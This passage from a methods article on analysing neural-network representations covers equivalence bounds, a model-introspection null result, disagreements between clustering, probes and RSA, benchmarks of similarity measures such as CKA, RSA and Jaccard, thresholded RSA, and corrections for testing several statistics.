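A third option is to report the tightest bound that the data support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* does this and calls the results "exclusion bounds" because they show which effects the data rule out without establishing that the remaining ones are negligible. Readers can then apply their own standard for what counts as negligible.

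Ferrara also takes this approach in reporting a null result about language models. Ferrara altered the models' activations and asked the models whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, and the equivalence test put the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points.

Two controls make this result informative. Ferrara trained a version of one model to report such changes, and it classified all 200 test runs correctly, so the method could detect a positive result. Linear probes also detected the changes from the activations, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. The activations therefore contained the information, but the models' answers did not reflect it.

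If the models' yes-or-no answers had varied freely, the standard error would have been about 0.3 percentage points, which is too large for a bound of 0.15. The answers were therefore probably the same in nearly all pairs. In Qwen2.5 7B, the yes-or-no answer never varied, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5, but the model's confidence in its answer separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. The equivalence test therefore supports a strong claim about the yes-or-no answers but not about graded reports.

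### When two statistics disagree

If clusters do not match the labels but a probe, a regression or RSA gives a clearly positive result, four further tests can separate the main explanations. It makes sense to test the untrained network first, because the positive result may not depend on training.

1. Run the positive analysis on untrained copies of the network and with shuffled labels. If the score remains high with shuffled labels, the analysis is faulty. If the untrained copies score as high as the trained network, the activations contain the information but the result is no evidence that training put it there.
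2. Calculate the property's variance share, and compare it with the shares of the largest principal components. If it is much smaller, remove those components and cluster again. In example B, the property has 1% of the variance, and removing the first component raises the ARI from about 0 to 1.
3. Sweep k, and compare the clusters with coarser and finer versions of the labels. If the ARI rises clearly at another level, the clusters follow the taxonomy but at a different level of detail.
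4. Replace hard labels with graded ones, and check whether RSA rises as it does in example A. If a regression also works within categories, the property probably varies by degree.

More than one explanation can apply at once. The emotion clusters that Iyer and colleagues found seem to reflect both the large variance between positive and negative emotion and labels that are finer than the clusters. The second test can also fail simply because removing large components deletes any part of the property that lies in them. A probe on the remaining components shows whether the property is still there.

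If instead the clusters match the labels but RSA is low, the researcher may have assumed the wrong distances between categories, as in example C. Same-or-different labels avoid this problem, but if very few pairs share a category, the researcher needs to compare the RSA score with the highest value those labels allow.

If the clusters match the categories but a linear probe fails on new data, the probe's threshold may have shifted, which the AUROC would reveal. Or each category may consist of several clusters that no single flat boundary can separate from the rest, in which case a probe with a hidden layer would succeed.

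### What comparisons of graded measures found

A researcher testing the claim that two networks share a geometry still has to choose among many graded measures. *ReSi* compared 24 of them on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks, so the benchmark uses six situations where researchers have good reason to expect some networks or layers to be more alike than others.

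Two tests check whether, among networks that differ only in their random seeds, pairs with less similar activations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual outputs. Three tests compare groups of networks trained with different proportions of random labels, artificial shortcuts of different reliability, or different amounts of altered input. Networks from the same group should be more similar to each other than to networks from other groups. The last test checks whether nearby layers are more similar than distant ones.

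The table shows results for BERT on film reviews and ResNet18 on photographs. Jaccard similarity is the number of nearest neighbors an item has in both networks, divided by the number it has in at least one.

| Test | CKA: BERT | CKA: ResNet18 | RSA: BERT | RSA: ResNet18 | Jaccard: BERT | Jaccard: ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
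| Difference in outputs | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Altered input | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The others measure how well similarity identifies pairs from the same group, where 1 means perfect separation.

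No measure consistently did best. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. *ReSi* tentatively recommends CKA or distance correlation for language models, Jaccard similarity for image networks and neighbor-based measures for graphs.

The perfect scores for shortcuts in ResNet18 are compatible with the experiments in which a single pixel produced a high RSA score, because *ReSi* tested the networks on images with random shortcuts. The randomization broke the link between the shortcut and the rest of the image. Dujmovic and colleagues recommend a similar remedy.

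Small differences in the table mean little, because each correlation with accuracy comes from 45 pairs of only ten networks. The benchmark's significance levels match those for 45 independent pairs, so they probably overstate the evidence. The details of a measure can also matter as much as the choice of measure. Two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first rescale the activations scored 0.49 and 0.86 on the random-label test in BERT.

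*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) improves on some of the weakest results by combining several layers of each network before calculating CKA. This raised the correlation with differences in accuracy from −0.06 to 0.43 in BERT, and from 0.48 to 0.58 in SmolLM2, a larger language model. The best choice of layers depended on the test, so anyone applying the method to new networks should choose the layers in advance. Khandait and Gerken acknowledge that their measures also do not perform well everywhere.

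In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 image networks on 20 datasets to find which similarity measures track behavior. They trained a linear readout on each network to classify the images, then measured how similar the readouts' answers and errors were for each pair of networks. This behavioral similarity correlated with Procrustes at 0.70, CKA at 0.66 and RSA at 0.53. The correlation was only 0.30 for linear predictivity, which uses regression to predict one network's activations from another's, and 0.22 for canonical correlation analysis.

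These correlations are much higher than most of those for accuracy in *ReSi*, probably because the two studies compared different kinds of networks. Bo and colleagues included untrained networks, which differ greatly from trained ones in both behavior and geometry. *ReSi* compared networks that differed only in their seeds, and a measure that separates trained from untrained networks can still be poor at comparing these. Bo and colleagues also measured behavior with new readouts rather than the networks' own outputs, so their results concern what a linear readout can recover.

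The best measure changes again if the aim is to identify a network's type. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) used 35 image networks from six families and scored each measure by how many standard deviations separated similarities within a family from the lower similarities between families. RSA scored highest at 3.79, followed by soft matching, which pairs individual units, at 3.61. Procrustes scored 3.20 and linear predictivity 2.38. Some of this separation may have little to do with how the networks work in general. For example, all the networks in one family were built on the ResNet-50 architecture.

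Linear predictivity was the weakest of the four measures in Wu and colleagues' comparison and near the bottom in Bo and colleagues' study. These results fit the problem with fitted weights that Avitan and Golan found. None of these benchmarks included a partition-based statistic such as the ARI, so they help to choose among graded measures but do not compare graded measures with partition-based ones.

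### Measures between the two families

Some measures keep part of the information about distances. They include neighbor overlap, spanning trees and CKA with a very short length scale. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, offer a version of RSA that lets the researcher choose how much to keep. It replaces each distance d, using a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u:

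- if d is at most l, the new distance is 0;
- if d lies between l and u, the new distance is (d − l) / (u − l);
- if d is at least u, the new distance is 1.

With l = 0 and u at the largest distance, this is ordinary RSA. If l and u are almost equal, the table contains almost only zeros and ones, and records only which items are neighbors. Unlike in a partition, item 2 can be a neighbor of both item 1 and item 3 without items 1 and 3 being neighbors. The table can therefore represent a chain or a ring.

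Whether this helps depends on the structure. In example C, placing both thresholds between the spread within groups and the smallest gap raises RSA with the same-or-different labels from 0.69 to 1. In example A, placing them between 0.4 and 2 lowers RSA with the graded labels from 0.77 to 0.16, because the only neighboring pairs that remain have different labels.

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested the method on brain scans of 24 people who viewed 62 images. They tried to identify which of eight brain regions a person's distance table came from by comparing it with the other people's average tables. Settings that emphasized neighbors did not differ significantly from those that kept most of the distances (p = 0.43). Settings that used only very close neighbors did worse. In a similar test with the layers of an image network, the first two kinds of setting again performed similarly when there was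 little noise, but those that kept most of the distances did better when there was more.

They conclude that the new method matches ordinary RSA at this task. The p-value of 0.43 alone does not establish a match. That would require an equivalence test with a bound on the difference in accuracy. A stronger reason to use the method is to test a theory that predicts only which items are neighbors. For example, a theory might predict that line orientations form a ring but not how far apart they lie. Many different distance tables would fit that prediction, and ordinary RSA can test only one at a time.

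### One preset statistic or several

Adjustable thresholds give a researcher more chances to find a favorable result. If someone tries 24 independent statistics at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 71%. In practice the statistics are correlated, which lowers this figure, but the search usually also covers layers, values of k and ways of pooling tokens. Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing a single statistic in advance.

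A researcher may also want a null result. Someone who hopes to show that a network does not represent some property could choose the ARI because it often misses properties with little variance. Choosing the statistic in advance prevents this only if the planted-signal check shows that the statistic has enough power.

The case for reporting several statistics is that each one misses some kinds of structure, as example B illustrates, and that disagreement between them can help explain a null result.

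These arguments are compatible if the researcher fixes one main statistic for each claim and reports the others as diagnostic tests, even when their results are unwelcome. Lin and Kriegeskorte give similar advice for their thresholds. A researcher can choose the thresholds from theory or separate data, or try a few settings and correct for multiple tests. In either case, the report should describe the whole search.

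The correction for multiple tests depends on whether the claim is that a property is present or that effects are small. To claim that a property is present because at least one of several statistics detects it, the researcher can use the same shuffling correction as for a search over layers or values of k, recording the smallest p-value across the statistics for each shuffle. This accounts for the correlations between the statistics. A claim that several effects all lie below their bounds requires each equivalence test to pass at the 5% level. It needs no further correction, because a single failure defeats it.
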